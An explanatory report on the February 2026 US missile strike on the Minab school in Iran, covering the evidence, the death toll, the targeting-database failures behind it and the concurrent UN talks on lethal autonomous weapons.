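# The Minab school strike and the March 2026 debate on autonomous weapons

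## The strike and the Geneva talks in outline

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in the southern province of Hormozgan. They killed about 156 people, 120 of them children. The school stood next to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, which Iran maintains alongside its regular army. The building had once been part of that compound, and US planners were using outdated intelligence about it. Within days critics were blaming artificial intelligence, because the US military was using AI software to help find and strike targets in Iran.

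On Monday 2 March, two days after the strike, government delegates began a five-day UN session in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Member states had set the dates at a meeting in 2025, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, so the timing had nothing to do with Iran. But the strike and the session were in the news the same week, and people on several sides of the debate have since treated one as evidence about the other.

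### The convention and its expert group

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 member states, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The treaty's rules about weapons are mostly in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind by wars. Campaigners often cite the laser protocol because states agreed on it in 1995, before any army had put such lasers into regular use. A binding rule on autonomous weapons could become a sixth protocol.

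No such protocol exists yet, and the body that met in March, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), had no power to write one. The CCW's members set up the group to study the subject, and it had been meeting for nine years. Despite its name, its participants are mostly diplomats, officers and government lawyers who speak for their states. Outsiders can also attend and contribute, and the papers UNODA lists for 2026 include one from the International Committee of the Red Cross as well as those from Egypt and Türkiye.

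The group was in the last year of its 2024–2026 mandate, with ten days of meetings that year, five in March and five starting on 31 August. The digital-policy observatory Digital Watch, in *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, summarises the group's task as formulating "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument—without prejudging its nature". Each part of that phrase is a compromise. An "instrument" may be anything from a treaty to a political declaration. "Elements" are parts that might later go into one, such as a definition or a list of prohibited uses. "Without prejudging its nature" means that a state could help draft the elements without conceding that the result should ever bind it.

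The group works from the rolling text, a draft that its chair revises as the discussion goes on. It has five parts, which delegates call boxes. Much of the argument over it concerns human control, the requirement that people keep real influence over the use of force. The draft's phrase is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves more room for interpretation. UNODA's document list has versions dated 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, so the draft that delegates had in March dated from ten weeks before the war began.

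These meetings work by consensus, which means that a proposal the chair puts to the room passes only if no delegation objects. The rule appeals to cautious governments because no majority can impose a text on them, and it gives the military powers a reason to keep taking part. It also lets the least willing state limit what the others can agree on. States that wanted a total ban on anti-personnel mines faced this problem in the 1990s and eventually wrote their treaty outside the CCW, without several of the states with the largest armies.

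The GGE reports to the convention's members, who decide what to do with its work. In 2026 that decision fell to the Seventh Review Conference, the stocktaking meeting that the CCW holds about every five years. Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, gave its dates as 16–20 November, but it overran into Saturday the 21st. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and the conference settled on a promise to "elaborate" an instrument instead. That wording is vaguer than a commitment to negotiate a treaty.

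### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. For example, when the crew of a warship switches on the automatic mode of a Phalanx gun, which many warships carry, the gun uses its radar and computer to pick out incoming missiles and fires at them without anyone approving the shot.

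A decision-support system is software that gathers and ranks information or proposes targets, while a person decides whether to attack. The relevant example in the Minab case is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software.

According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven, which the US company Palantir builds, combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identified which friendly unit was best placed to hit a given target and generated options for the attack, including the direction of approach and the munition. The account comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who was speaking at a Palantir conference on 12 March. Although he had every reason to present the software at its most capable, he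 described it as preparing attacks, not launching them by itself.

Decision-support systems differ from autonomous weapons in whether a person or the system decides to attack a particular target, regardless of how carefully that decision is made. An officer who approves a proposed target after a glance at the screen is still using decision support. A ship's gun that fires by itself is still an autonomous weapon, even if a sailor stands beside the off switch the whole time. A decision-support system can therefore leave people with very little real influence, while an autonomous weapon can operate under fairly tight supervision in a narrow role. Much of the confusion about Minab comes from taking "AI helped to choose the target" to mean "AI chose the target".

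### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

International humanitarian law, which military lawyers often call the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in war, including the use of both kinds of system. It applies to every party, whoever started the fighting and whatever weapon they use. Three of its principles come up often in the debate.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian buildings from military ones, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. A school is a civilian building and can lose its protection if an armed force uses it for military purposes, but it doesn't lose that protection because it was part of a military base years earlier.

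Proportionality concerns attacks on lawful targets. Commanders must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Lawyers apply this test to what the commander could reasonably have known beforehand, so the death toll may prompt the inquiry but doesn't determine its outcome.

Precaution applies before and during an attack. Planners must take constant care to spare civilians. This includes doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military before anyone fires at it, choosing means and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and calling the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian.

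The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts that the Human Rights Council created in 2022, concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. On that finding, the case is mainly about distinction, because the missiles hit the building their operators targeted and it was a school, and about precaution, because someone should have found out that it was a school before the strike. If a missile meant for the Revolutionary Guard compound next door had brought down the school, much of the legal argument would have been about proportionality.

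Delegates in Geneva raise the same principles when they ask whether a machine can recognise a civilian building, whether anyone can program a judgement about excessive harm, and who calls off an attack when no person is watching. On the second day of the March session, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, was scheduled to preview a field manual on these questions. UNODA's notice describes the manual as a catalogue of realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, with legal questions for states to work through.

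### What was known, and when

The order of events matters more than usual here, because the diplomatic calendar and the investigations ran on separate tracks.

- 28 February 2026: US missiles hit the school in Minab.
- 2–6 March: The GGE held its first session of the year.
- 5 March: Reuters (2026) published its first report that US military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible.
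- 11 March: Michigan Public (2026), a US radio network, carried an unnamed US official's statement that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. The military had opened a formal investigation, which it expected to last months.
- 17 March: A member of the UN fact-finding mission told journalists that its own inquiry was at an early stage.
- 18 March: Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who put the blame on human beings.
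- 31 August–4 September: The GGE held its second and last session under the mandate.
- 17 September: The UN mission published its report, by AP's dating. A UN News article, Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), puts the release on the Monday of that week instead.
- By 20 September: Bloomberg, the US news agency, had published an account of the Pentagon's internal review. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a news item in the Russian business daily, summarised it that day: old intelligence, late updates to satellite images and too much trust in AI.
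- 21 November: The CCW Review Conference ended.

When the March session closed, the public did not know why the missiles had hit a school and knew little about whose missiles they were. The Reuters report of 5 March, the session's fourth day, gave little detail beyond the suspicion of US responsibility. Dawn's version, *US investigation points to likely US responsibility in Iran school strike* (2026), notes that Reuters had been unable to establish what evidence the investigators had, what type of munition hit the school, who was responsible and why the United States might have struck it. On the last day of the session, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither the United States nor Israel had yet accepted responsibility. Experts who had looked at satellite photographs thought the tight pattern of damage fitted a targeted airstrike, but such photographs can't show how a building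 came to be on a target list.

Anyone who called the Minab strike an AI failure that week was guessing. Albergotti traces the suspicion to earlier reports that the US military had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the capture of Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro, and to a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. People were already arguing about AI in war when the school was hit, which made AI a ready explanation.

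The second GGE session ended on 4 September, about two weeks before the two fuller accounts of the strike, the UN mission's report and Bloomberg's, appeared. Delegates still had to rely on the March reporting, including the preliminary finding against the United States and the claim that people were at fault. Of the year's three meetings on autonomous weapons, only the Review Conference in November could draw on the fuller accounts. Even those are incomplete on the internal US targeting process. AP noted in September that the Trump administration had neither accepted responsibility directly nor released the findings of the Pentagon's investigation, so the public was relying on journalists' sources for that information.

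The March and September accounts also seem to conflict over AI's role. Albergotti's sources blamed humans, not AI, while the review, according to Vedomosti's summary, listed excessive trust in AI among the causes. The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since trusting AI too much is a human error. Neither account describes a weapon choosing the school by itself.

The strike figures in the debate about autonomous weapons even though no autonomous weapon carried it out. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, in which machines do part of the work and people the rest. On this view, if people can rely on a machine this badly while they still make the decision, removing them from the decision should worry us more. But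 one could also conclude that a human decision-maker was present at Minab and did not prevent the mistake, so a rule requiring one would protect fewer civilians than its supporters hope. Both arguments use a mistake made with people in charge to support a claim about weapons that act without them, which leaves open what the strike can prove about autonomous weapons.

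## What happened at the school

Most of what outsiders know about the strike comes from satellite images, a few videos, and the accounts of survivors and relatives. Iran's authorities shut off nearly all of the country's internet that day, and the human rights groups that studied the case in March had to work remotely. Even so, the physical evidence settles most of that month's disputes. The number of missiles and the number of dead took longer to establish, and some early claims about both still circulate.

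### A school beside a naval base

The school stood at the north-eastern corner of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. According to *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), the compound belongs to a missile brigade responsible for coastal defence. A satellite picture from October 2013 shows the building inside the compound's outer wall, which has raised guard posts and a controlled entrance. In another from October 2016, new walls separate that corner from the rest of the compound, and it has three gates of its own. One of Amnesty International's sources said the building had once been the compound's command headquarters, but Amnesty could not establish when it became a school.

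Human Rights Watch (2026) used about 40 satellite images from the past 25 years to narrow the dates. The inner wall went up between February and September 2016, along with a street entrance that had no security post, so pupils could come and go without entering the base. Two watchtowers less than 50 metres from the building disappeared that year. By August 2017 a football pitch had appeared in the courtyard.

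The longest investigation came from Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, that reconstructs attacks from images. It worked partly with Sky News, and both published in July. Samaneh Moafi, the group's assistant director of research, described the results in Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”*. She said the visible military features disappeared slightly earlier, in October 2015. By 2018, she said, blue and pink paint on the walls marked the boys' and girls' schools, and satellite pictures show children in the playgrounds.

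Anyone could also have found the school online. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes dozens of photographs of the children and their activities. Forensic Architecture used such photographs, some from January 2026, to build a digital model of the interior, and Moafi said her team had checked every room and found only a school. The school's own photographs are weak evidence about anything it might have wanted to hide, but Human Rights Watch, working mainly from other material, also found no sign of military use.

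The military status of the compound next door is less clear. Amnesty treated it as a working military installation, while Human Rights Watch could not tell how much of it was in military use. It contained a clinic run by the Guard's navy, and Moafi listed a cultural centre, a café, a supermarket and a car wash in the immediate surroundings. US planners were using information from before the school was separated from the base.

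### The morning of 28 February

Saturday is the first day of the Iranian school week, so the children were in class when US and Israeli strikes began across the country at about 9:45. Amnesty's sources said that staff started phoning parents at around 10:00, about 15 minutes before the authorities announced that all schools would close. Other accounts put the calls later. Airwars (2026), a group that compiles records of civilian deaths, cites a mother who was called at 11:00 and many parents who had half an hour or less between the first notice and the explosion. Many pupils lived in villages outside the city. Teachers stayed with the children whose families had not arrived.

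Later evidence suggests that the strike happened at about 11:20, not at 10:45 as Iranian officials first said. A satellite picture from 10:23 shows the building still intact, which is consistent with both times. A teacher who survived remembered standing in the schoolyard with her preschool class at around 11:16 when the first missile hit. The first reports on social media came shortly after 11:30, and the earliest video that Human Rights Watch found went online at 11:47. The internet shutdown could have delayed these posts, but probably not by a whole hour.

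*Two Waves of Bombing*, by the open-source investigators at Bellingcat, uses shadows in a video to estimate when the attack happened. The direction of a shadow depends on the location and the time of day, so researchers who know where a video was filmed can estimate when. Iran's foreign ministry released the video, which was probably filmed from an electricity substation just over 2.5 kilometres away. Bellingcat estimated that it was filmed between 10:30 and 11:30. At least ten missiles hit the area in 50 seconds, and the fourth explosion, nine seconds after the first, was at or near the school. Another damaged building stood about 100 metres from the school, so Bellingcat would not say which of the two the fourth missile had hit.

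In Forensic Architecture's more definite reconstruction, nine strikes landed over a minute and a half, beginning at around 11:20. The first landed 130 metres from the school, and the fourth hit the school ten seconds later, which was not enough time to get anyone out of the building. A nine-year-old boy who had been playing in the yard ran to his classroom when he heard the first explosion and died there. The two groups differ on the number of strikes and how long they lasted, but agree on where the school came in the sequence.

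### Two missiles or three

Airwars counts at least two missiles on the school and the pharmacy beside it. The teacher in the yard said the first hit the school steps and the second hit the building less than a minute later. An 11-year-old pupil remembered a gap of a few seconds. But a spokesman for Iran's education ministry said there were three attacks on the school, and several newspapers repeated that number.

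An account in the Iranian newspaper Etemad may explain the difference. Etemad Online (2026) described two missiles striking the school in quick succession but attributed the deaths at the school and the pharmacy to three missiles in total. If the third hit the pharmacy, the count of two is correct for the school and the count of three is correct for both sites together. The UN fact-finding mission also concluded that two missiles had hit the school.

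A more serious claim is that the strike was a "double tap", which usually means a second attack on the same place, timed to catch the people who come to help. Middle East Eye reported this in March, citing two Red Crescent medics and a bereaved parent. They said that after the first missile, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents, and then a second missile hit the room. Moving the pupils and making the calls would have taken several minutes, but the survivors who were in the school that morning remembered less than a minute between the missiles.

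The accounts may conflict partly because of the order in which people remembered events. According to The Siasat Daily's *Report reveals horrors of US missile strike on school in Iran’s Minab*, witnesses also told Sky News that staff had moved most of the girls into an upstairs prayer room and that a missile hit it directly. Staff could have moved them after hearing that the war had begun, before anything hit the school. Two missiles within a minute look more like one planned attack on a building than a trap for rescuers.

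A second attack came much later that day, but its known impacts were on the compound. Bellingcat's shadow analysis puts it between 13:30 and 14:30, when three missiles hit the Guard's clinic and two other buildings while families and rescue workers were still digging at the school. Jeremy Scahill, lead author of an investigation by the US outlet Drop Site News, stressed this second wave in Democracy Now!'s *The School That Became a Grave* (2026) and rejected the idea that the school was collateral damage.

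Moafi argued that US forces had ample opportunity to recognise their mistake before they fired again, because Iranian news channels were reporting the attack on a school by about 13:45. The strength of that argument depends on when the second wave hit, since the reports would have been public for 45 minutes at 14:30 but would not yet have existed at 13:30. However, a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military itself had evidence "almost immediately" that the school site had been struck. Nothing public shows whether the people who ordered the second wave had seen that evidence, or whether they meant to hit rescuers.

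### How investigators identified the weapon

No public video shows the missile that hit the school clearly enough to identify it, so investigators had to infer what it was from the damage and from other strikes on the same site.

Human Rights Watch found that munitions had directly hit at least eight structures, including the school, and probably ten. Several roofs had small round holes where a missile had entered before exploding. This pattern points to accurate guided weapons and makes a stray missile, including a failed Iranian one, very unlikely. That mattered because a rumour had spread that the Revolutionary Guard had hit the school. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* set out to refute that rumour.

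Some observers took the precision as evidence of intent, and on 3 March Al Jazeera (2026) suggested that the school was probably targeted deliberately. But an accurate hit shows only that the attackers meant to strike that building, not whether they knew who was inside.

Israel's military told Human Rights Watch that it was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed on 2 March that the US Navy had fired Tomahawk cruise missiles in southern Iran on the day of the attack. Two days later he showed reporters a map of US and Israeli strikes that included Minab.

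On 8 March the Iranian news agency Mehr published a seven-second video of a missile diving into a building in the compound. NPR's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) identified the building as probably the clinic. Amnesty's analysts recognised the wings and large squared fins of a Tomahawk. Smoke was already rising from the direction of the school, and NPR thought the school had been hit shortly before. Bellingcat's analysis of the shadows later showed that the two strikes were at least an hour apart.

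Iranian state television also showed missile fragments that it said came from the school. Bellingcat identified them as parts of a Tomahawk, and The New York Times matched a contract number on one piece to a Tomahawk contract. The United States is the only party to the war that has Tomahawks.

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, nearly all of it reached investigators through the Iranian state. Bellingcat could not confirm where the fragments came from, and it found added annotations and a few frames out of order in one of the foreign ministry's videos. It asked the ministry for longer footage and got no reply before publication. Second, the Tomahawks visible on film are from the afternoon attack, so the videos alone do not prove that a Tomahawk hit the school in the morning. In March, Amnesty International said it could not independently verify whether a similar missile had hit the school.

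American officials have since supplied much of the missing information. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described the preliminary finding of 11 March as a US "targeting error". *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) drew on Bloomberg's September account of the Pentagon's review and said that two Tomahawks had struck the school and its grounds. The officials had no obvious reason to invent evidence against their own side, and their account fits the pictures.

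### Counting the dead

The total changed for weeks, and so did the number of children in it.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the count | Dead | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Head of Mizan, the Iranian judiciary's news agency | 150, adding up his categories | 120 (66 boys, 54 girls) |
| 4 March | Iranian state media | 168 | – |
| 9 April | Prosecutor of Minab County | 156 | 120 (73 boys, 47 girls) |
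| 8 October | Airwars | at least 157 | 123 |

Other early reports ranged from 165 to 180. The high numbers were probably due in part to the state of the bodies. A spokesman for the Iranian parliament's health commission said that about 40 per cent could not be identified at first. In early March the head of the provincial judiciary reported 140 identified victims and another 25 still to be identified, for a total of 165. If some of the unidentified remains belonged to people already on the list, the total would have been too high. The prosecutor did not give this explanation, but his figure of 156 followed DNA testing and replaced the official 168.

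His count of 156 consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers (all women), seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and the six-month-old fetus of a pregnant teacher. The authorities had identified and buried 155 of them. Searchers found only some clothing and a shoe from the other, a small boy.

Independent checks have largely confirmed this, though no outside body has examined the remains. In the first week, Human Rights Watch had a list of 57 names from the local governor's office and added 25 from other sources, including writing on coffins and body bags. Photographs from 2 March showed at least 100 new grave sites. Airwars then spent months looking for each name in interviews, funeral notices and family accounts. One part of its record, written when it had matched 152 of the prosecutor's 156 names, still gives a minimum of 152 dead, including 117 children. Its updated summary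 gives 157 dead, including 123 children.

The figure of 123 children also appears in Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's investigation. It differs from the prosecutor's by only three, perhaps partly because he counted pupils and Airwars counted children. Between 150 and 160 people died, about 120 of them children, and the evidence does not support a much more precise count.

The claim that "more than 150 girls" died is wrong. It goes back to 1 March, when the Minab prosecutor's office announced through Iran's state news agency that 150 "innocent school girls" had died. Two days later, the judiciary's news agency gave a breakdown that added up to 150 people of all ages, including 54 girls. The head of that agency mistakenly gave the total for pupils as 110, although his figures for boys and girls added up to 120.

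The building held a boys' school on the ground floor and a girls' school above it, each with its own head teacher. Etemad reported an enrolment of 186 boys, 174 girls and 43 preschool children. According to IranWire, officials and state media insisted throughout the first days that it was a girls' school, until it became clear that boys were among the dead. Foreign news organisations repeated this description, and some kept using it after the casualty lists contradicted it. Boys make up about three-fifths of the children in the prosecutor's final count.

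The old total of 168 has also remained in use since the prosecutor reduced it to 156. Two months after the reduction, before the football World Cup in June, Iran's players wore pins with the number 168.

### What the US government has said

On 4 March US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the military was investigating the strike and that "we, of course, never target civilian targets". On 7 March President Trump said that Iran was responsible, citing the inaccuracy of its weapons. Two days later he blamed "Iran or somebody else", but according to PolitiFact he told reporters that he was "willing to live with" whatever the investigation found. On 10 March a White House spokesperson promised that the Defense Department would release a full report.

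The press reported the preliminary finding against the United States the next day, but the US government did not adopt it publicly. According to Airwars, as of June the government had gone no further than saying that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. It thereby acknowledged American strikes at that place and time without admitting that they killed anyone at the school.

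By July the delay itself had caused a dispute. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, a Jerusalem Post article citing CNN, reported that the inquiry had interviewed service members involved in the strike but had published nothing. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress called for the findings on 13 July. When Fox News asked Trump about the missile fragments that month, he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake might have caused the strike, then added that "it's also possible that those images that you have are AI-generated". He doubted that there could ever be a conclusive report. Asked whether he would release one, he said "I guess so" and that the military might have reasons not to.

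Other evidence contradicts the suggestion that the images were fake. Commercial satellites photographed the damage, investigators matched the videos to buildings visible from above, and Associated Press reporters later visited the ruined classrooms. Trump has also said that "mistakes are made" and that nobody hit the school on purpose, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that Iran was responsible.

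In mid-October Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would withhold its findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) and Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) covered the story, and Crust News added that the report had been all but finished for months. Both outlets are openly hostile to the administration, but the underlying reporting was Bloomberg's. On 17 November, Amann and Dannenbaum's *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026) still assessed the strike's legality from "the available evidence", which suggests that the Pentagon had not yet published its findings.

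## How the school came to be on the target list

Without the Pentagon's report, nearly everything outsiders know about the targeting error comes from anonymous officials who spoke to a few American news organisations. The New York Times (2026) reported the first findings on 11 March, and Ali and Stewart (2026) confirmed the main one for Reuters the same day in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*. Bloomberg described the military's disconnected databases in late June. CNN reported on 7 July that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence, and Bloomberg described a longer chain of failures in September.

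Many other outlets have repeated these reports, which makes the evidence look broader than it is. For instance, Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026) and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026) both retell the CNN story, so they add no evidence beyond CNN's three sources.

Before a military strikes a fixed target such as a naval compound, intelligence staff normally record the site in a database, planners nominate it as a target, analysts and lawyers check it, specialists choose a weapon for it, and a senior commander approves the strike. Someone could notice a school at any of these steps, but each person also has reason to assume that someone else has already checked.

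### The target record

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps a database of thousands of places that US forces might attack. According to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post report that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, each place has an identification number and one agency responsible for keeping its record up to date. A person familiar with the process said that for the Minab site this was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters that ran the war.

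The target record was wrong. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that the data CENTCOM received from the DIA labelled the school building as a military target, and that CENTCOM officers used that data to create the strike coordinates. This is the best supported of the leaked findings, because several news organisations got it from their own sources and satellite images show what was missing from the record. In March, investigators did not yet know how the old data had reached CENTCOM or whether the DIA had anything newer.

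The age of the data is also unclear. CNN's sources said the information on the compound was more than ten years old, which would date it to early 2016 at the latest. Various readings of satellite images put the school's separation from the base between 2013 and 2016. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. Both could be true if planners had a newer picture attached to an older description. A picture from 2019 would have shown the new walls and the football pitch. In that case, the military already had an image that revealed the mistake, and either people misread it or nobody compared it with the label.

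Reports also conflict on what the Americans thought the building was. One person told the Post that US intelligence had identified it as a factory and that it was an approved target. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area, but could not say whether US forces had hit the school by mistake or believed it was the depot. A third remembered "some confusion" at first about why the building was on the list. CNN's sources later spoke of a naval base.

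These descriptions point to two different mistakes. Planners may have aimed at the intended building but been wrong about its use, or they may have meant to hit a real arms depot but had the wrong location. Later reporting supports the first explanation. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, summarises Bloomberg's September account and lists an incorrect classification of the site among the failures. A naval base can contain both a workshop and an arms store, so "factory", "depot" and "base" may all have described parts of the same compound. That is a guess, and no official has publicly explained the labels "factory" and "depot".

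Another plausible inference is that the school was listed as a target because the base was. If one record covered the whole compound, each building inside the old outer wall would have stayed a military target until someone removed it from the record. The second attack on the compound, a few hours after the morning strike on the school, fits this explanation. It hit the clinic, which had stood behind its own walls since 2022. But the Revolutionary Guard's navy ran the clinic, so planners could have chosen it for other reasons.

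The record was probably out of date partly because for years few analysts had reason to look at it. According to The New York Times, Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and countries such as China and North Korea. Trump then made the navy one of the main targets of the war, and the compound was among the first places US forces attacked.

### The analyst's note of 2019

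In 2019 a US government intelligence analyst noticed that the site looked different and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the information never reached the commanders who relied on it. Bloomberg reported this in June, and The Decoder summarises the version that ran in the Los Angeles Times.

Accounts differ on how explicit the analyst's note was. A letter of 24 July from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) describes an analyst who raised concerns about the accuracy of the military label, while a letter of 13 July from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) describes a remark about a school. A note that the building was now a school should have been enough to take it off any target list, whereas a note about new walls and gates would only have been a reason to look again. The letters cannot settle which the analyst wrote, because both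 senators relied on press reports, and Schiff's letter calls the failures deeply troubling "if accurate".

Bloomberg's sources said that the military reviewed the site several more times in the years after this note, but no one updated the database. According to Chennamkulath, at least some analysts had spotted the changes. These accounts suggest that the military had no reliable routine for moving a correction from one system to another.

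The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. The DIA has been replacing it with a more automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

The government already knew about these problems. In Syria in the mid-2010s, US target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. When Bloomberg asked the DIA about the flaws and the delay, a spokesperson did not address them directly and spoke in general terms about the thorough work of its analysts.

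Old software is only part of the explanation. According to CNN's sources, both MIDB and MARS indicated that information about targets in Iran needed updating before use. Even without the analyst's note, the people preparing the strikes had reason to know the record was unreliable.

### The warnings that commanders bypassed

CNN reported that the system planners used to develop targets automatically issued warnings when intelligence was too old. Common Dreams quotes CNN as saying that senior officers received messages that the information "needed to be re-vetted". A senior officer had to approve each target before it went on a strike list, so someone with authority had to accept the old records. Two of the three sources said commanders had done so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

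If this is right, the strike resulted partly from a decision to take a known risk. The evidence is weaker than the evidence for the outdated record, because all three sources are anonymous and only two gave the motive. CNN repeated the claim a week later in Cohen's article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. CENTCOM declined to comment, citing the investigation.

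The number of targets with such warnings would also matter. If almost every older record had one, commanders could have learned little from a warning about which sites were dangerous to hit. They could still have held back every site that nobody had rechecked, but this would have made the first day's target list much shorter.

CNN's sources blamed the pressure to produce targets. Summarizing the CNN report for China's state news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, 袁 (2026) reports that Pentagon leaders pushed officers for targets in the final stage before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts had thousands of records to update and could not finish. They started with targets such as missile launchers and aircraft, which could move and posed the most direct threat to US forces. Fixed sites had lower priority, and the compound in Minab was among those they did not reach.

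This was a reasonable order in which to update the records, but it does not explain why planners had to strike the compound on 28 February. They could have postponed strikes on unchecked fixed sites for a few days while analysts caught up, unless they thought something inside the compound posed an urgent threat. The leaked accounts mention no such threat.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post figure cited by Air Force Times. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's September report, the order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, and staff had much less time to finalize the targets than in earlier conflicts. With Maven's help, work on target lists that had once taken hours took them minutes.

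The preparations had started long before that order. The Israeli military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. A former senior US defence official told the Post that the United States had been developing targets for a war with Iran for decades, and that he would be surprised if the Minab facility had not already been on a list. Hundreds of locations were added to the list in the final weeks, though it is unclear whether the school was one of them. In his letter, Schiff objected that commanders had ignored the warnings even though the administration had spent weeks planning the war. The rush may explain why nobody caught the error in February, but the record had been wrong for about ten years by then.

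### Checks before the strike

Checking a site again can keep old data from leading to a bad strike. When the DIA's information is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with satellite pictures from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. A picture from December 2025, two months before the war, shows dozens of children playing in the schoolyard.

Former military officials told Albergotti that reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had seen anything odd, they would usually have asked for a closer check using software that compares old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did. The former officials said that reviewers who saw a current photograph without an older one for comparison would have had little reason to doubt the label. The walls may have given them little reason to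 doubt it, but that is harder to believe of a painted playground.

US targeting doctrine also provides for "target vetting", an optional, separate check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but Bloomberg could not establish whether it had begun vetting them. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Three people familiar with vetting told the Post that, given the speed and scale of the operation, older targets might not have been vetted again. Neither statement is evidence of whether this target was vetted.

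Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career during two decades in which the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Wars against small armed groups don't require staff to keep reviewing thousands of buildings in another country, so the shortage may have been easy to ignore until the United States attacked Iran.

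Civilian-harm specialists should have provided another check. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) explains that these teams check that targets are military and help draw up no-strike lists, which include schools. Before the war, Hegseth cut their staff by about 90 per cent. According to Erfan, fewer than 20 of these specialists were left in the Defense Department, and the team at CENTCOM went from ten people to one. CNN's sources gave the same numbers for CENTCOM. Bloomberg's sources said that no civilian-harm official had reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

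It is harder to say whether a full team would have saved the school. Ten people facing 1,000 targets would have had 100 each, and if they had worked only from the official database, they would have seen the same false label. However, people compiling a no-strike list look for the schools and hospitals in an area, whatever the target database contains, and this school was easy to find. It was even in Iranian business listings. The cuts therefore weakened a check that had a reasonable chance of working, but that they caused the strike is an inference.

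### Weapon, approval and launch

After planners accept a target, they choose a weapon and an aim point and estimate the likely harm to civilians nearby. That estimate was little use here because it covers only the area around a target, and the record had made the school itself the target. The missile's accuracy then made the mistake worse, since a less accurate missile might have missed the building.

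Legal advisers review a target before a commander approves it. The commander is usually a three-star officer, or someone higher if the target is sensitive. The name of the officer who approved this one is not public. Albergotti's sources said that if anyone had identified the building as a school, it would have come off the list. This is probably true, but it also shows how much the lawyers and the commander depended on the record, since a school labelled as part of a naval base would not have looked sensitive to them.

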